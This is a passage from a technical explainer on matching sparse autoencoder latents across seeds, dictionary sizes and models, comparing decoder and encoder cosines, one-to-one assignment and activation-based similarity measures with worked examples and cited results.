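A maximum matching is the largest possible set of one-to-one pairs whose similarities all reach a given threshold. One way to compute it is to replace every similarity with 1 if it reaches the threshold and 0 if it doesn't, then solve the usual assignment problem. The number of matched pairs is never lower than the Hungarian algorithm's count on the original similarities at the same threshold, and never higher than the nearest-neighbour count from either side.

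A higher count isn't necessarily a better description. In the two-latent example, the maximum matching replaces a pair that is almost certainly the same direction with two pairs that only just qualify. Maximum matching also determines how many latents have a match, but not always which ones. If four latents of A share a single possible partner in B, the matching includes an arbitrary one of the four. It is therefore better for describing whole dictionaries than particular latents.

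Peng and colleagues also use a stricter "exclusive" matching, which keeps a link only if neither latent has another link. In the three-latent example with a threshold of 0.7, the maximum matching finds two pairs. The exclusive matching finds none, because A1 links to both B1 and B2, and B1 links to both A1 and A2. Comparing the two counts is a convenient way to check how often the choice of partner is ambiguous.

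### Dictionaries of different sizes

Nearest-neighbour pairing works for dictionaries of any size, but the direction matters even more when the sizes differ. The forum post *Stitching SAEs of different sizes* compares GPT-2 SAEs with 768 and 1,536 latents and notes that the measure isn't symmetric, with one direction producing 768 scores and the other 1,536. One latent in the larger SAE fires on the token "with" and has a cosine similarity of 0.99 with a latent in the smaller SAE. Another fires on "make sure", but its closest counterpart has a cosine similarity of 0.35 and fires on words such as "suggest" and "note". Pairing from the smaller SAE to the larger would never reveal that the smaller SAE lacks the "make sure" latent, because only the smaller SAE's latents get a score.

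Conjecture always matched latents from the smaller dictionary to the larger, which suits the question of whether the larger one keeps what the smaller one found. Peng and colleagues asked the same question about SAEs trained on two text embedding models. About 70% of the decoder directions in SAEs with 4,096 latents had a match at a threshold of 0.7 in each of five larger SAEs, the largest with 131,072 latents.

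One-to-one assignment can also match dictionaries of different sizes, leaving some latents of the larger one without a partner. Dictionaries of 768 and 1,536 latents can form at most 768 pairs, so a perfect result is 100% of the smaller dictionary but 50% of the larger. A match percentage is therefore uninterpretable unless the reader knows which dictionary it refers to. The same problem can arise between seeds if a researcher removes dead latents first, because the two runs may have different numbers left. In one of Jedryszek and Crook's SAEs with a weight penalty, only 1,699 of 16,384 latents passed their filter.

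### More than one partner

Another response to shared neighbours is to allow a latent several partners but limit how much each can take. Suvorikova, Latypov and colleagues (2026), in *When Are Two SAE Latents the Same Feature?*, object that separate pairwise similarities don't account for how all the latents share the available counterparts. They use optimal transport, a method for moving one distribution onto another as cheaply as possible. Each latent gets a weight $a_i$ or $b_j$, its share of its SAE's total squared activation over a set of texts. The method then looks for a table of amounts $P_{ij}$:

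$$\max_{P \ge 0} \sum_{i,j} P_{ij}\, s(i,j), \qquad \sum_j P_{ij} = a_i, \quad \sum_i P_{ij} = b_j$$

(This leaves out a smoothing term that Suvorikova and colleagues add, and restates their cost as a similarity.) Suppose that in the three-latent example A's weights are 0.6, 0.2 and 0.2, and B's are 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. The best plan splits A1's weight evenly between B1 and B2 (0.3 each) and sends all of A2's to B1 and all of A3's to B3. The weighted average similarity is 0.79. If every latent had the same weight, the one-to-one assignment would again be optimal.

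With this weighting, a latent that never fires does not affect the result, whereas one-to-one assignment would have to pair it with another latent. The weighting also requires running text through the model, even to compare decoder directions.

Li (2026), in *Sparse Autoencoder Attribution Graphs Are Decided at the Margin*, relaxes the pairing further by writing each decoder direction of one run as a combination of a few directions from the other, $D_A \approx D_B M$. A permutation is the special case in which $M$ has a single 1 in every row and column and zeros elsewhere. These methods suit features that one SAE represents with a single latent and another splits among several.

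### Cost

Finding nearest neighbours takes one pass through the cosines, which can be done in blocks if memory is short. The Hungarian algorithm's running time grows with the cube of the number of latents. EleutherAI reports that for SAEs with 131,000 latents, the version in the Python library SciPy took 8 hours and more than 300 GB of memory. The table of cosines accounts for much of that memory, since its 17 billion entries take up 137 GB at eight bytes each.

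Cubic growth means that doubling the dictionary size multiplies the time by about eight. At that rate, a million latents would take more than five months, and 16,384 latents should take only about a minute. Gerasimov and colleagues, whose SAEs had 16,384 latents, give the amount of computation as one reason for using nearest neighbours, but 95 comparisons at about a minute each would have been manageable.

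Their other, stronger reason was that they wanted to estimate, for each latent separately, how often something similar reappears in a new run. With nearest-neighbour pairing, the estimate for one latent doesn't depend on the rest of its dictionary, whereas one-to-one assignment can deprive a latent of its match by assigning that match to a neighbour in the same SAE.

A cosine threshold of 0.7 greatly reduces the computation needed for one-to-one matching. Few pairs of latents reach the threshold, and a maximum matching needs only those pairs instead of all 17 billion entries.

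### How much the choice changes in practice

For SAEs that differ only in their seed, the choice has made little difference so far. Paulo and Belrose compared the two rules on SAEs with 32,768 latents, trained on Pythia-160M. The shared fraction was 42% with the Hungarian algorithm and essentially the same with nearest neighbours. The vast majority of latents had the same cosine under both rules. Where the nearest neighbour gave a higher cosine, the Hungarian algorithm had matched that neighbour to another latent. The average cosines under the two rules also moved together as they varied the number of latents, the number active at once and the length of training, with the nearest-neighbour average always slightly higher.

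Gerasimov and colleagues checked their GPT-2 results in the same way. The sets of latents that the two rules matched had an intersection over union of 0.978. Any latent with an assigned partner at the 0.7 threshold also has a nearest neighbour at that threshold, so the one-to-one set lies inside the nearest-neighbour set. Requiring separate partners therefore removed only about 2% of the matches.

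Peng and colleagues found the same with SAEs trained on different data. Depending on the pair of datasets, 26% to 59% of decoder directions had a match under maximum matching and 25% to 57% under exclusive matching. Few latents can have had more than one candidate at the 0.7 threshold, because the exclusive figures would otherwise have been much lower.

The geometry of a single dictionary indicates when to expect a larger difference. If two latents of A both have a cosine of at least $c$ with the same latent of B, the cosine between them is at least

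$$2c^2 - 1.$$

For $c = 0.9$ this bound is 0.62, so two latents can share a partner only if they resemble each other. For $c = 0.7$ it is about −0.02, so even perpendicular latents can share a partner that lies halfway between them. Shared partners should therefore be more common when the threshold is low, when one SAE merges features that the other separates, or when a dictionary has clusters of similar latents.

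The last condition varies with the training method. Braun and colleagues measured the cosine similarity between each latent and its nearest neighbour in the same dictionary. The average was 0.17 higher in an ordinary SAE than in one trained only to preserve the model's output. Anyone can run this check on a single SAE before deciding whether one-to-one assignment is worth the extra time.

These results also help explain the gap in Jedryszek and Crook's handwritten-digit experiment, where 48% of latents passed under nearest-neighbour pairing and 1.7% under the stricter rule. If one-to-one pairing usually removes a few percent of the matches, most of the drop probably comes from requiring the encoder directions to match too. This is an inference, because Jedryszek and Crook don't report the share for one-to-one pairing by decoder alone, and SAEs trained on images of digits may contain many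 more near-duplicates than those trained on language models.

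## Encoder or decoder directions

A latent's decoder direction determines what it adds to the reconstruction, while its encoder direction and bias determine when it fires. Latents from two runs can have similar decoder directions but different encoder directions, or the reverse, so the measured overlap depends on whether one or both must match.

Two latents can have the same decoder direction and never fire together. They can also have perpendicular decoder directions and identical codes, if the concepts they represent always occur together and equally strongly. Suvorikova and colleagues prove that both extremes can occur even in SAEs that reconstruct every input perfectly.

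### Why a latent's two directions part

Training often starts with each latent's encoder direction equal to its decoder direction. Gao and colleagues introduced this initialization to prevent dead latents, and Paulo and Belrose used it too. If all the decoder directions were perpendicular, the encoder and decoder directions could stay equal, because the dot product of the input with a latent's decoder direction would equal the correct activation for that latent.

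Overlap spoils this. Take two latents with decoder directions $(1, 0)$ and $(0.6, 0.8)$, and an input that needs them to fire at 2 and 5:

$$2\,(1, 0) + 5\,(0.6, 0.8) = (5, 4)$$

With encoder direction $(1, 0)$ and no bias, the latent that should fire at 2 fires at 5, because the other latent's contribution adds $0.6 \times 5 = 3$. With encoder direction $(1, -0.75)$, it fires at $5 - 3 = 2$. This direction is perpendicular to $(0.6, 0.8)$, so the other latent's contribution doesn't affect the latent's activation.

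Costa and Tolooshams (2026), in *Interference Beyond Geometry in Concept Extraction*, work this out for any number of active latents. Leaving out the common offset, write the input as $x = \sum_j z_j d_j + r$, where $r$ is the reconstruction error. The activation of an active latent $i$ then satisfies

$$z_i = (w_i \cdot d_i)\, z_i + \sum_{j \ne i} (w_i \cdot d_j)\, z_j + \beta_i + w_i \cdot r.$$

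Ideally $w_i \cdot d_i = 1$ and $w_i \cdot d_j = 0$ for every other active latent $j$, so that latent $i$ responds only to its own contribution. An SAE has more latents than dimensions, so $w_i$ can't be perpendicular to all the other decoder directions. It mainly needs to be close to perpendicular to those of latents that often fire at the same time as latent $i$. The bias $\beta_i$ also helps, but because it is a single number, it can cancel only the average interference.

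Costa and Tolooshams tested these predictions on four types of SAE with 16,384 latents, trained on Pythia-160M. When they let the encoder differ from the decoder, pairs of latents that often fired strongly together tended to have decoder directions with a positive cosine. But the dot products between one latent's encoder direction and the other's decoder direction stayed close to zero. Bricken and colleagues had noticed the same thing in their base64 latents, which had similar decoder directions but less similar encoder directions.

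The angle between a latent's encoder and decoder directions varies a lot between SAEs. Neel Nanda's *Open Source Replication & Commentary on Anthropic's Dictionary Learning Paper* found a median cosine of 0.5 between the two. *Disentangling Dense Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders* (2024) found a mean of 0.57, with lower values for latents that had a close neighbour in the dictionary, as the interference account predicts. *What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?* (2026) found about 0.8 for public SAEs on the language model Gemma-2-9B, falling to about 0.55 in early layers. It found much lower values for SAEs on Llama-3.1-8B.

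These tilts are large. If a latent's encoder direction tilts away from its decoder direction only enough to be orthogonal to one neighbour's decoder direction, its encoder-decoder cosine is $\sqrt{1 - \rho^2}$, where $\rho$ is the cosine between the two decoder directions. A cosine of 0.5 would require $\rho$ to be about 0.87. In a real SAE, the tilt is more likely to come from many neighbours, each with a smaller overlap.

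Absorption can produce the same tilt. In absorption, a latent for a general concept fails to fire when a more specific concept is present, because the specific concept's latent supplies its contribution instead. For example, a latent for words beginning with L might not fire on "lion". Let the general concept be $(1, 0)$ and suppose the specific concept, which never occurs without it, adds $(0, 1)$. An SAE can use one fewer active latent by pointing the specific latent's decoder direction along $(1, 1)$ and giving the general latent the encoder direction $(1, -1)$. The general latent then has activation 1 on $(1, 0)$ and 0 on $(1, 1)$.

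Here too the encoder direction is perpendicular to the other latent's decoder direction, so one can't tell from the weights alone whether the tilt removes interference or hides a concept that is present. In the toy models from the forum post *Toy Models of Feature Absorption in SAEs*, forcing the encoder to equal the decoder eliminated absorption.

### The encoder direction depends on the other latents

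It follows that two runs can learn the same decoder direction and still give it different encoder directions. Here is the encoder direction that a latent with decoder direction $(1, 0)$ needs in three small dictionaries:

| Decoder direction of the other latent | Encoder direction needed | Its cosine with (1, 0) |
|---|---|---|
| No other latent | (1, 0) | 1 |
| (0.6, 0.8) | (1, −0.75) | 0.8 |
| (0.6, −0.8) | (1, 0.75) | 0.8 |

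Suppose two runs each have a latent with decoder direction $(1, 0)$, but its neighbour has decoder direction $(0.6, 0.8)$ in one run and $(0.6, -0.8)$ in the other. The two $(1, 0)$ latents match perfectly by decoder cosine, but the cosine between their encoder directions is only 0.28.

In a space with hundreds of dimensions, tilts caused by unrelated neighbours would be roughly perpendicular to each other. If each encoder direction has a cosine of $c$ with the shared decoder direction, the two encoder directions then have a cosine of about $c^2$ with each other, as with decoder directions that drift from a common start. For the encoder cosine to reach 0.7, $c$ would have to be at least 0.84. At the 0.57 measured for text embeddings, the encoder cosine would be about 0.32 even though the decoder directions were identical. Comparing encoder directions therefore tests whether a latent's neighbours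 have reappeared, as well as the latent itself.

### Two assignments for the same pair of SAEs

Paulo and Belrose compared both encoder and decoder directions in their main experiment. They trained TopK SAEs with 32,768 latents on the output of the sixth MLP of Pythia-160M (an MLP is the part of a transformer layer that processes each token separately). They minimised the squared reconstruction error over the first 8 billion tokens of the Pile, Pythia's training text. Each batch had 32 sequences of 2,049 tokens, so training took about 122,000 steps.

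Each SAE received the same data in the same order, and only the random starting weights differed, which isolates the effect of the seed. The shared order probably also makes the runs easier to match than runs on shuffled data would be. Lim, Dasari and colleagues (2026) make the same point about their own shared-order experiments in *Neighbor Crowding Predicts Feature Stability in Sparse Autoencoders*.

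Paulo and Belrose then ran the one-to-one assignment twice, using the decoder cosines to get a pairing $\pi_{\mathrm{dec}}$ and the encoder cosines to get $\pi_{\mathrm{enc}}$.

Each latent's encoder and decoder directions are equal before training, so both give the same table of cosines and must lead to the same assignment. After training, the two assignments can differ.

Paulo and Belrose plotted each latent's encoder and decoder cosine similarities with its assigned partner. The two similarities are strongly correlated, and the points form two clusters, one with both high and one with both low. According to EleutherAI, the encoder and decoder assignments usually give a latent the same partner. Latents with the same partner in both assignments mostly have high similarities, averaging 0.72, while the rest usually have low ones, averaging 0.33.

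The correlation suggests that encoder tilts are related across seeds. If they were unrelated, many latents with nearly identical decoder directions would have mediocre encoder cosines, and there would be no large cluster with both cosines high. A plausible explanation is that when a latent reappears in another run, the neighbours that affect its encoder tend to reappear too.

### The conjunctive rule

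To count shared features, Paulo and Belrose combined the two assignments "to err on the side of conservatism". A latent $i$ counts as shared only if

$$\pi_{\mathrm{dec}}(i) = \pi_{\mathrm{enc}}(i) = j, \qquad \cos(d_i, d'_j) \ge 0.7, \qquad \cos(w_i, w'_j) \ge 0.7.$$

The decoder assignment alone counts the latents whose decoder cosine with their assigned partner is at least 0.7. Also testing the encoder cosine and requiring both assignments to give the same partner can only remove latents from this group. The same reasoning applies to the encoder assignment, so the conjunctive share is never higher than the share under either assignment alone.

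The share of latents that pass both tests can be much lower than the share that pass either one alone. If 70% pass by decoder and 60% pass by encoder, between 30% and 60% pass both, depending on how much the failures overlap. Requiring both tests to match a latent to the same partner could reduce the share further. Paulo and Belrose reported that 42% of latents met all these requirements for their main pair of SAEs.

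The same-partner condition probably removes very few latents beyond those the cosine tests already exclude. EleutherAI reports that the 0.7 threshold alone excludes over 99% of the latents on which the assignments disagree. Using only the same-partner condition is more lenient, but more than 30% of latents still fail it in SAEs with 131,000 latents.

### Agreement on a partner is not similarity

*Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* reports results under both the lenient and strict rules. It compares each SAE trained on 5, 25 or 50 million tokens with an SAE trained on 500 million. The lenient measure, encoder-decoder agreement, is the share of latents for which $\pi_{\mathrm{enc}}$ and $\pi_{\mathrm{dec}}$ give the same partner, regardless of the cosines. The strict measure, the "shared" figure, uses the full conjunctive rule. BatchTopK is a variant of TopK that selects the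 largest activations across a whole batch of inputs.

| Model | SAE | Same partner, 5M tokens | Same partner, 50M | Shared, 5M | Shared, 50M |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-2B | ReLU | 76% | 85% | 28% | 47% |
| Gemma-2-2B | BatchTopK | 67% | 83% | 2% | 29% |
| Qwen3-8B | ReLU | 70% | 82% | 19% | 30% |
| Qwen3-8B | BatchTopK | 66% | 85% | 1% | 18% |
| Pythia-160M | ReLU | 74% | 80% | 24% | 32% |
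| Pythia-160M | BatchTopK | 47% | 69% | 2% | 15% |

For the BatchTopK SAE on Gemma at 5 million tokens, the average decoder cosine of assigned pairs was 0.454. The two assignments agreed on two thirds of the latents, but only one latent in 45 passed the strict rule.

The encoder and decoder assignments can also both match latents that represent different things. They both matched one Gemma pair with an average cosine between 0.4 and 0.6, but a language model described one latent as medical vocabulary and the other as mathematical expressions, code and formatting. In a pair with an average above 0.8, both latents fired on comparative adjectives and adverbs.

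The study also proves a result on when the two assignments must agree. It makes four assumptions:

- Both SAEs have the same design and minimise the same objective on the same kind of data.
- As the data grow, the average loss on the training sample approaches the expected loss, uniformly over all possible weights.
- Training gets ever closer to the lowest loss achievable on the sample.
- All SAEs with the lowest expected loss contain the same encoder and decoder directions, apart from their order, and any SAE with clearly different directions has a clearly higher loss.

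Each run then approaches the same best solution, so the runs also approach each other. In symbols, with all directions at unit length,

$$\min_{\pi} \sum_i \|d_i - d'_{\pi(i)}\|^2 \to 0, \qquad \min_{\pi} \sum_i \|w_i - w'_{\pi(i)}\|^2 \to 0$$

in probability. If the best pairing also beats every other by a fixed margin, for encoder and decoder alike, the probability that $\pi_{\mathrm{enc}} = \pi_{\mathrm{dec}}$ tends to 1. The argument treats each run separately, so it would apply equally to two seeds.

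The last two assumptions are the problem. If seeds differ because training stops in different local optima, as Paulo and Belrose believe, neither more data nor a unique best solution would make the runs reach the same solution. The theorem also doesn't hold in reverse, since agreement between the assignments doesn't imply that either cosine is high, as the study notes.

There are two reasons to doubt that the agreement figures measure what different seeds share. First, an SAE that starts with equal encoder and decoder directions has perfect agreement before training, so some of the agreement at small budgets may be left over from initialization. Not all of it can be, since agreement rises with more data. Second, the compared SAEs may have started from the same weights. In two of the study's three example pairs, the matched latents have the same index in both dictionaries (2782, for example).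 With at least 16,384 latents per SAE, this would be very unlikely if the starting weights were unrelated.

### End-to-end SAEs

An ordinary SAE has to reproduce the activation vector, which tightly constrains its decoder directions. Braun and colleagues trained end-to-end SAEs, which only have to preserve the language model's final output. They replaced GPT-2's activations with the SAE's reconstructions and penalised the difference between the resulting next-token probabilities and the original ones. Under this training, a decoder direction can change in any way that has no effect on later layers.

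Braun and colleagues found the low similarity between seeds for these SAEs by comparing only decoder directions. The latents could still have detected the same things in both runs and merely added different vectors that had the same effect on the output. In that case, comparing decoders would have understated how much the runs agreed.

A reader raised this possibility in a forum discussion of the paper and later tested it on the published SAEs. The reader mostly reproduced the decoder result, then calculated encoder cosines and the overlap between the sets of tokens on which latents fired. Token overlap across seeds was much lower for the end-to-end SAEs, and the reader concluded that these SAEs do learn different latents from different seeds.

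The check also required removing latents that had fired fewer than ten times, because including them produced a spurious peak at exactly 1 in the token overlaps. Adding a penalty for errors in later layers restored the similarity between seeds. The penalty also removes much of the freedom that makes a decoder-only comparison doubtful.

### Where each rule goes wrong

In ordinary TopK SAEs, latents with matching decoder directions usually fire together. Lim and colleagues trained SAEs with 8,192 latents on Pythia-70m from three seeds and paired latents by nearest decoder direction, with a threshold of 0.7. Among latents that had a match in both other runs, the median correlation between the activations of a latent and its match was 0.90, compared with at most 0.03 for the second-closest latent in the other run.

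The correlation was highest, at 0.95, for latents with many close neighbours in their own dictionary, and lowest, at 0.87, for the most isolated ones. This again suggests that whole neighbourhoods reappear together, because latents with many close neighbours should have had the least reproducible encoders if those neighbours differed freely between runs.

A decoder-only similarity score is less trustworthy when the decoder has barely moved during training. *Feature Lottery?* (2026) followed a single SAE with 2,048 latents on Pythia-160M. After one-to-one assignment, the average cosine between its random initial decoder directions and its final ones was 0.895. Between consecutive checkpoints, it was at least 0.984. The paper matches latents by their activations instead, because decoder cosines can stay this high even when the latents' firing patterns are unrelated.

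One of the paper's explanations, that large sets of random directions can be paired almost perfectly, can't be right because 2,048 random directions in 768 dimensions would have an average cosine of only about 0.12 with their partners. A simpler explanation is that the decoder directions moved about 27° from where they started while the encoder changed what the latents responded to. Two SAEs that shared starting weights, as McCann's may have, would then look similar when compared by their decoder directions.

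How well decoder similarity predicts when a latent fires also depends on how the SAE chooses its active latents. *Beyond SAEs* includes MP-SAE, an SAE that picks latents one at a time, each to explain what the previous ones left over. Whether a latent fires depends directly on which others the SAE has already picked, so a similar decoder direction is a weaker guide to when it will fire. Across seeds on an image model, MP-SAE's paired latents had an average decoder cosine of 0.694, but their codes had an average correlation of only 0.276.

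Using encoder directions alone would introduce a different error, counting thousands of uninterpretable latents as matches. More than half the latents in Nanda's replication fired on fewer than one token in 10,000, and nearly all of these had almost the same encoder direction but different decoder directions. The same encoder direction appeared with other seeds. Encoder-based assignment among these latents would also be essentially arbitrary, because swapping two partners would hardly change the total. The conjunctive rule excludes these latents because their decoder directions don't match.

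The conjunctive rule errs in the other direction when dictionaries contain near-duplicates. Suppose two latents in each run have these cosines:

| Pair | Decoder cosine | Encoder cosine |
|---|---|---|
| A1–B1 | 0.95 | 0.90 |
| A1–B2 | 0.94 | 0.88 |
| A2–B1 | 0.94 | 0.88 |
| A2–B2 | 0.92 | 0.88 |

The decoder assignment pairs A1 with B2 and A2 with B1, because their cosines total 1.88, against 1.87 for the other pairing. The encoder assignment pairs A1 with B1 and A2 with B2, with a total of 1.78 against 1.76. Because the two assignments disagree, the rule counts no latents as shared, although every cosine in the table is at least 0.88. A single assignment that maximises the average of the encoder and decoder cosines would avoid this. Such cases seem rare in the SAEs EleutherAI tested, given how few latents with disagreeing assignments reach the threshold.

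The encoder threshold is a more serious problem. A latent can add the same vector in both runs and fire on nearly the same inputs, yet fail the threshold because different neighbouring latents have shifted its encoder direction. This is most likely when encoder and decoder directions are far apart within each SAE, which is easy to check before comparing runs. The conjunctive rule is then too strict for a researcher who wants to know whether a direction reappears, but someone who plans to use the latent as a detector has good reason to care about the encoder. Publishing the decoder-only and encoder-only shares next to the conjunctive one would show how much each condition removes, and the two assignments already contain the numbers needed.

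## Matching latents by when they fire

A latent's weights give only indirect evidence of when it fires. Running both SAEs on the same inputs and comparing their latents' activations is more direct. The comparison reflects everything that determines an activation, including the bias and the rule that selects the active latents, neither of which affects the encoder or decoder cosine similarity.

### Four ways to compare two codes

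Let $z_i(t)$ be the activation of latent $i$ of one SAE on token $t$, and $z'_j(t)$ that of latent $j$ of the other. The most common measure is the Pearson correlation over all tokens:

$$r_{ij} = \frac{\sum_t \big(z_i(t)-\mu_i\big)\big(z'_j(t)-\mu'_j\big)}{\sqrt{\sum_t \big(z_i(t)-\mu_i\big)^2}\;\sqrt{\sum_t \big(z'_j(t)-\mu'_j\big)^2}}$$

The means $\mu_i$ and $\mu'_j$ include the tokens on which the latents are silent. Leaving out the means gives the code cosine:

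$$\cos(z_i, z'_j) = \frac{\sum_t z_i(t)\, z'_j(t)}{\sqrt{\sum_t z_i(t)^2}\;\sqrt{\sum_t z'_j(t)^2}}$$

The Jaccard index uses only the sets of tokens on which the latents fire, $S_i$ and $S'_j$, and not how strongly they fire:

$$J_{ij} = \frac{|S_i \cap S'_j|}{|S_i \cup S'_j|}$$

For image models, *Beyond SAEs* also uses a coarser measure. These models cut an image into patches and treat each patch as a token. A latent's footprint lists its average activation on each image $g$, whose tokens are $T_g$:

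$$F_i(g) = \frac{1}{|T_g|} \sum_{t \in T_g} z_i(t)$$

The similarity of two latents is then the cosine of their footprints. The scale of a ReLU latent is arbitrary, but multiplying all of its activations by a positive constant changes none of the four measures.

### An example in which they disagree

Take three images of four tokens each. Latent A belongs to one SAE, and B, C and D are candidates for its partner in the other:

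| Latent | Image 1 | Image 2 | Image 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10, 0, 0, 0 | 1, 1, 0, 0 | 1, 0, 0, 0 |
| B | 10, 0, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 0, 0 |
| C | 1, 0, 0, 0 | 1, 1, 0, 0 | 10, 0, 0, 0 |
| D | 0, 10, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 1, 1 | 0, 1, 0, 0 |

Latent B fires only on the token where latent A fires most strongly. C fires on exactly the same tokens as A but fires most strongly on a different one. D fires as strongly as A on the same images, but always on different patches.

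| Pair | Pearson, these 12 tokens | Pearson, 12,000 tokens | Code cosine | Jaccard | Footprint cosine |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A–B | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.25 | 0.98 |
| A–C | 0.09 | 0.21 | 0.21 | 1 | 0.23 |
| A–D | −0.16 | 0.00 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

The best partner for A is B by correlation or code cosine, C by Jaccard and D by footprint.

A few large values can dominate the correlation and the code cosine. The first token contributes 100 of A's squared length of 103, so B, which fires only on that token, has a code cosine of 0.99 with A despite missing the other three tokens on which A fires. Jaccard has the opposite weakness, because it counts an activation of 0.01 as much as one of 10.

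The second Pearson column adds 11,988 tokens on which none of the latents fires. These shared zeros leave the other three measures unchanged, but they pull the means toward zero, and the correlation approaches the code cosine. For the typical latent, which is silent on nearly every token, the two are practically the same. They differ for latents that fire on a large share of tokens. (Simply counting the tokens on which two latents agree would be useless. A and D never fire together, yet they agree on 99.9% of the 12,000 tokens because both are usually silent.)

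The measures also give different scores when one latent fires more rarely than the other. Suppose one latent fires on a fraction $f$ of the other's tokens and nowhere else, and each fires at a constant strength. The code cosine is then $\sqrt{f}$ and the Jaccard index is $f$. If one SAE has a single base64 latent and the other has a latent that fires on half of the same tokens, the code cosine is 0.71 and the Jaccard index is 0.5. If the second latent fires on only a tenth of them, the scores are 0.32 and 0.1. A threshold that suits one measure will therefore be too strict or too lenient for another.

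Comparing latents by the whole images they fire on also partly measures which things people photograph together. *Beyond SAEs* proposes ConSDL, which replaces the encoder with a separate optimisation for each input. Five ConSDL latents had a decoder cosine above 0.7 with a single "beer bottle" latent in a ReLU SAE, but they responded to more specific things, such as bottle necks, bubbles and beer in glasses. Because these things appear in the same photographs, the sets of images on which the five latents fired had pairwise Jaccard indices of 0.36 to 0.57.

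### From neurons to latents

Researchers compared units by their activations long before SAEs became popular. In *Convergent Learning* (2015), Yixuan Li, Jason Yosinski and colleagues took pairs of convolutional networks and correlated every unit in one with every unit in the other. They paired the units once allowing repeats and once one-to-one, the two rules SAE researchers use today. Units in the first two layers matched better than those in the next three. They suggested that one reason might be that two networks devote different numbers of units to the same thing. If one network represents human faces with six units and another with five, the two sets can span the same space without matching one-to-one.

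Bricken and colleagues applied the method to SAEs. They trained dictionaries on two one-layer language models and correlated the latents of one dictionary with those of the other. The latents correlated more strongly across models than the neurons did. This supported their view that SAEs find features that separately trained models share but individual neurons obscure.

*Towards Universality* (Wang, Ge et al., 2025) compared Pythia-160M, a transformer, with Mamba-130M, which carries information forward in a running state instead of looking back at earlier tokens through attention. It found a similar gap between latents and neurons. Each Pythia latent's highest correlation with any Mamba latent averaged 0.681, while the equivalent average for neurons was 0.291.

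### Why comparisons between models use codes

Decoder cosines are meaningless between models that use different coordinates. Codes can still be compared, because rotating a model's activations and its SAE together leaves every latent's code unchanged.

Coordinates can change within a single training run. *Features of SAEs are universal* compares Pythia-70m at steps 3,000 and 143,000. Applying one checkpoint's SAE to the other's activations gave an explained variance of −0.86, which rose to 0.73 after a rotation. McCann calls this the most dubious part of the work because it covers only one layer of one run. If it holds more generally, researchers who follow latents across checkpoints should compare codes too.

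In *Sparse Autoencoders Reveal Universal Feature Spaces Across Large Language Models*, another version of their universality paper, Lan, Torr and colleagues (2024) match latents by activation correlation because the order of latents is arbitrary. They then score the paired decoder directions with measures that ignore rotations, to account for the difference in coordinates. In *Semantic Convergence*, Zhu and O'Brien (2025) do the same for the Gemma-2 models with 2 and 9 billion parameters and find the strongest overlap in the middle layers.

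Wang and colleagues' study is particularly useful because it separates the effect of the SAE from that of the model. They ran a million tokens through SAEs with 24,576 latents at every layer and took each Pythia latent's highest correlation across all layers of the other model. They then repeated the search with a Pythia model trained from another seed, and with new SAEs trained on the original Pythia model. The table gives the average highest correlation, including repeats with computer code in place of web text and with TopK SAEs in place of ReLU ones:

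| What changes | ReLU, web text | ReLU, computer code | TopK, web text |
|---|---|---|---|
| SAE training only | 0.806 | 0.806 | 0.726 |
| Pythia's seed as well | 0.725 | 0.782 | 0.680 |
| Pythia to Mamba | 0.681 | 0.745 | 0.643 |

In every column, retraining the SAE alone accounts for most of the shortfall from 1. In the first column, retraining the SAE lowers the value by 0.194, changing the model's seed lowers it by another 0.081, and changing the architecture lowers it by only 0.044 more. Researchers who compared Pythia with Mamba without a same-model comparison could easily mistake differences that come from training the SAEs for differences between the models.

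Wang and colleagues also made this correction for each latent, subtracting its best correlation in the other Pythia model from its best correlation in Mamba. The difference was less than 0.05 in either direction for more than 60% of latents.

Two latents with a low correlation may still represent the same concept. Pairs with correlations near 1 mostly fired on single tokens, such as a particular suffix or punctuation mark. Latents with broader themes usually scored between 0.3 and 0.8. Wang and colleagues attribute this to differences in strength, since both latents fire on the theme but each fires more strongly on different examples, as A and C do above. A pair that responded to the phrase "more or less" had a correlation of 0.83. In a pair with a correlation of 0.355, one latent fired on kinds of intellectual work and the other on words related to books, videos and events. Most latents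 with correlations below about 0.2 had no clear meaning.

Because of this, Wang and colleagues could not identify any latent as specific to one architecture. A latent with a poor match might be absent from the other model, or it might have a counterpart that fires most strongly on different inputs. Jaccard would be less sensitive to that difference, so computing it for the same pairs would help distinguish the two cases.

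Comparing codes between models also requires the same tokens in both. Lan and colleagues therefore compare only models with the same tokenizer, the program that splits text into tokens. Even then, two models may represent the same thing at different positions. Wang and colleagues found that Mamba often writes information about a token into its running state one position later. If this delay shows up in the latents, a Pythia latent and its Mamba counterpart could fire one token apart and have a correlation near zero, like A and D. Averaging activations over a passage, as footprints do over an image, would help with both problems, but it would also make concepts that occur in the same passages harder to tell apart.

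### What it costs

Comparing codes means running the language model and both SAEs over a body of text, and the result depends on the text. In Wang and colleagues' study, switching to source code raised the Pythia–Mamba average by 0.064. Lan and colleagues saw only small changes after switching between two collections of web text, which differ much less than prose and source code do.

Rare latents are the most serious difficulty. Lan and colleagues used 30,000 tokens for the main Pythia comparison and 22,500 for Gemma. A latent that fires on one token in 10,000 would fire about three times in 30,000 tokens, with roughly a 5% chance of not firing at all. In a million tokens it would fire about 100 times. More than half the latents in Nanda's replication fired less often than once in 10,000 tokens.

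Correlation scores are erratic for latents that rarely fire. If two latents each fire once, their correlation is exactly 1 if they fire on the same token and about 0 if they fire on neighbouring tokens. If a latent never fires, its correlation with any other latent is undefined. Researchers can exclude latents below a minimum number of firings, but the overlap figure then describes only the latents that fire more often, so they should also report how many they excluded.

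Very common latents are also a problem. Many of Lan and colleagues' pairs fired most strongly on padding, spaces, line breaks or punctuation, and including them lowered the similarity scores considerably. Lan and colleagues removed these pairs, along with pairs correlated below 0.1 and latents that shared a partner. With good public SAEs, 20 to 30% of the pairs remained, so the high similarity they report applies to a minority of the dictionary.

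They also tried both kinds of pairing on the same two SAEs, each with 16,384 latents, trained from different seeds on a one-layer model of children's stories. They scored each pairing by SVCCA, which measures how similar the two sets of decoder directions are as a whole, regardless of rotation. Pairing by activation correlation scored 0.73, which rose to 0.94 after they removed latents that fired on full stops and padding. Pairing by decoder cosine scored 0.92.

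Matching latents by their decoder weights seemed to do as well as matching them by their activations, with much less work. But the decoder cosines averaged 0.9, and no two latents had the same nearest neighbour. This would be surprising if the SAEs were trained from independent seeds, but natural if they shared their starting weights. If they did, the comparison makes decoder cosine look better than it would for independent seeds.

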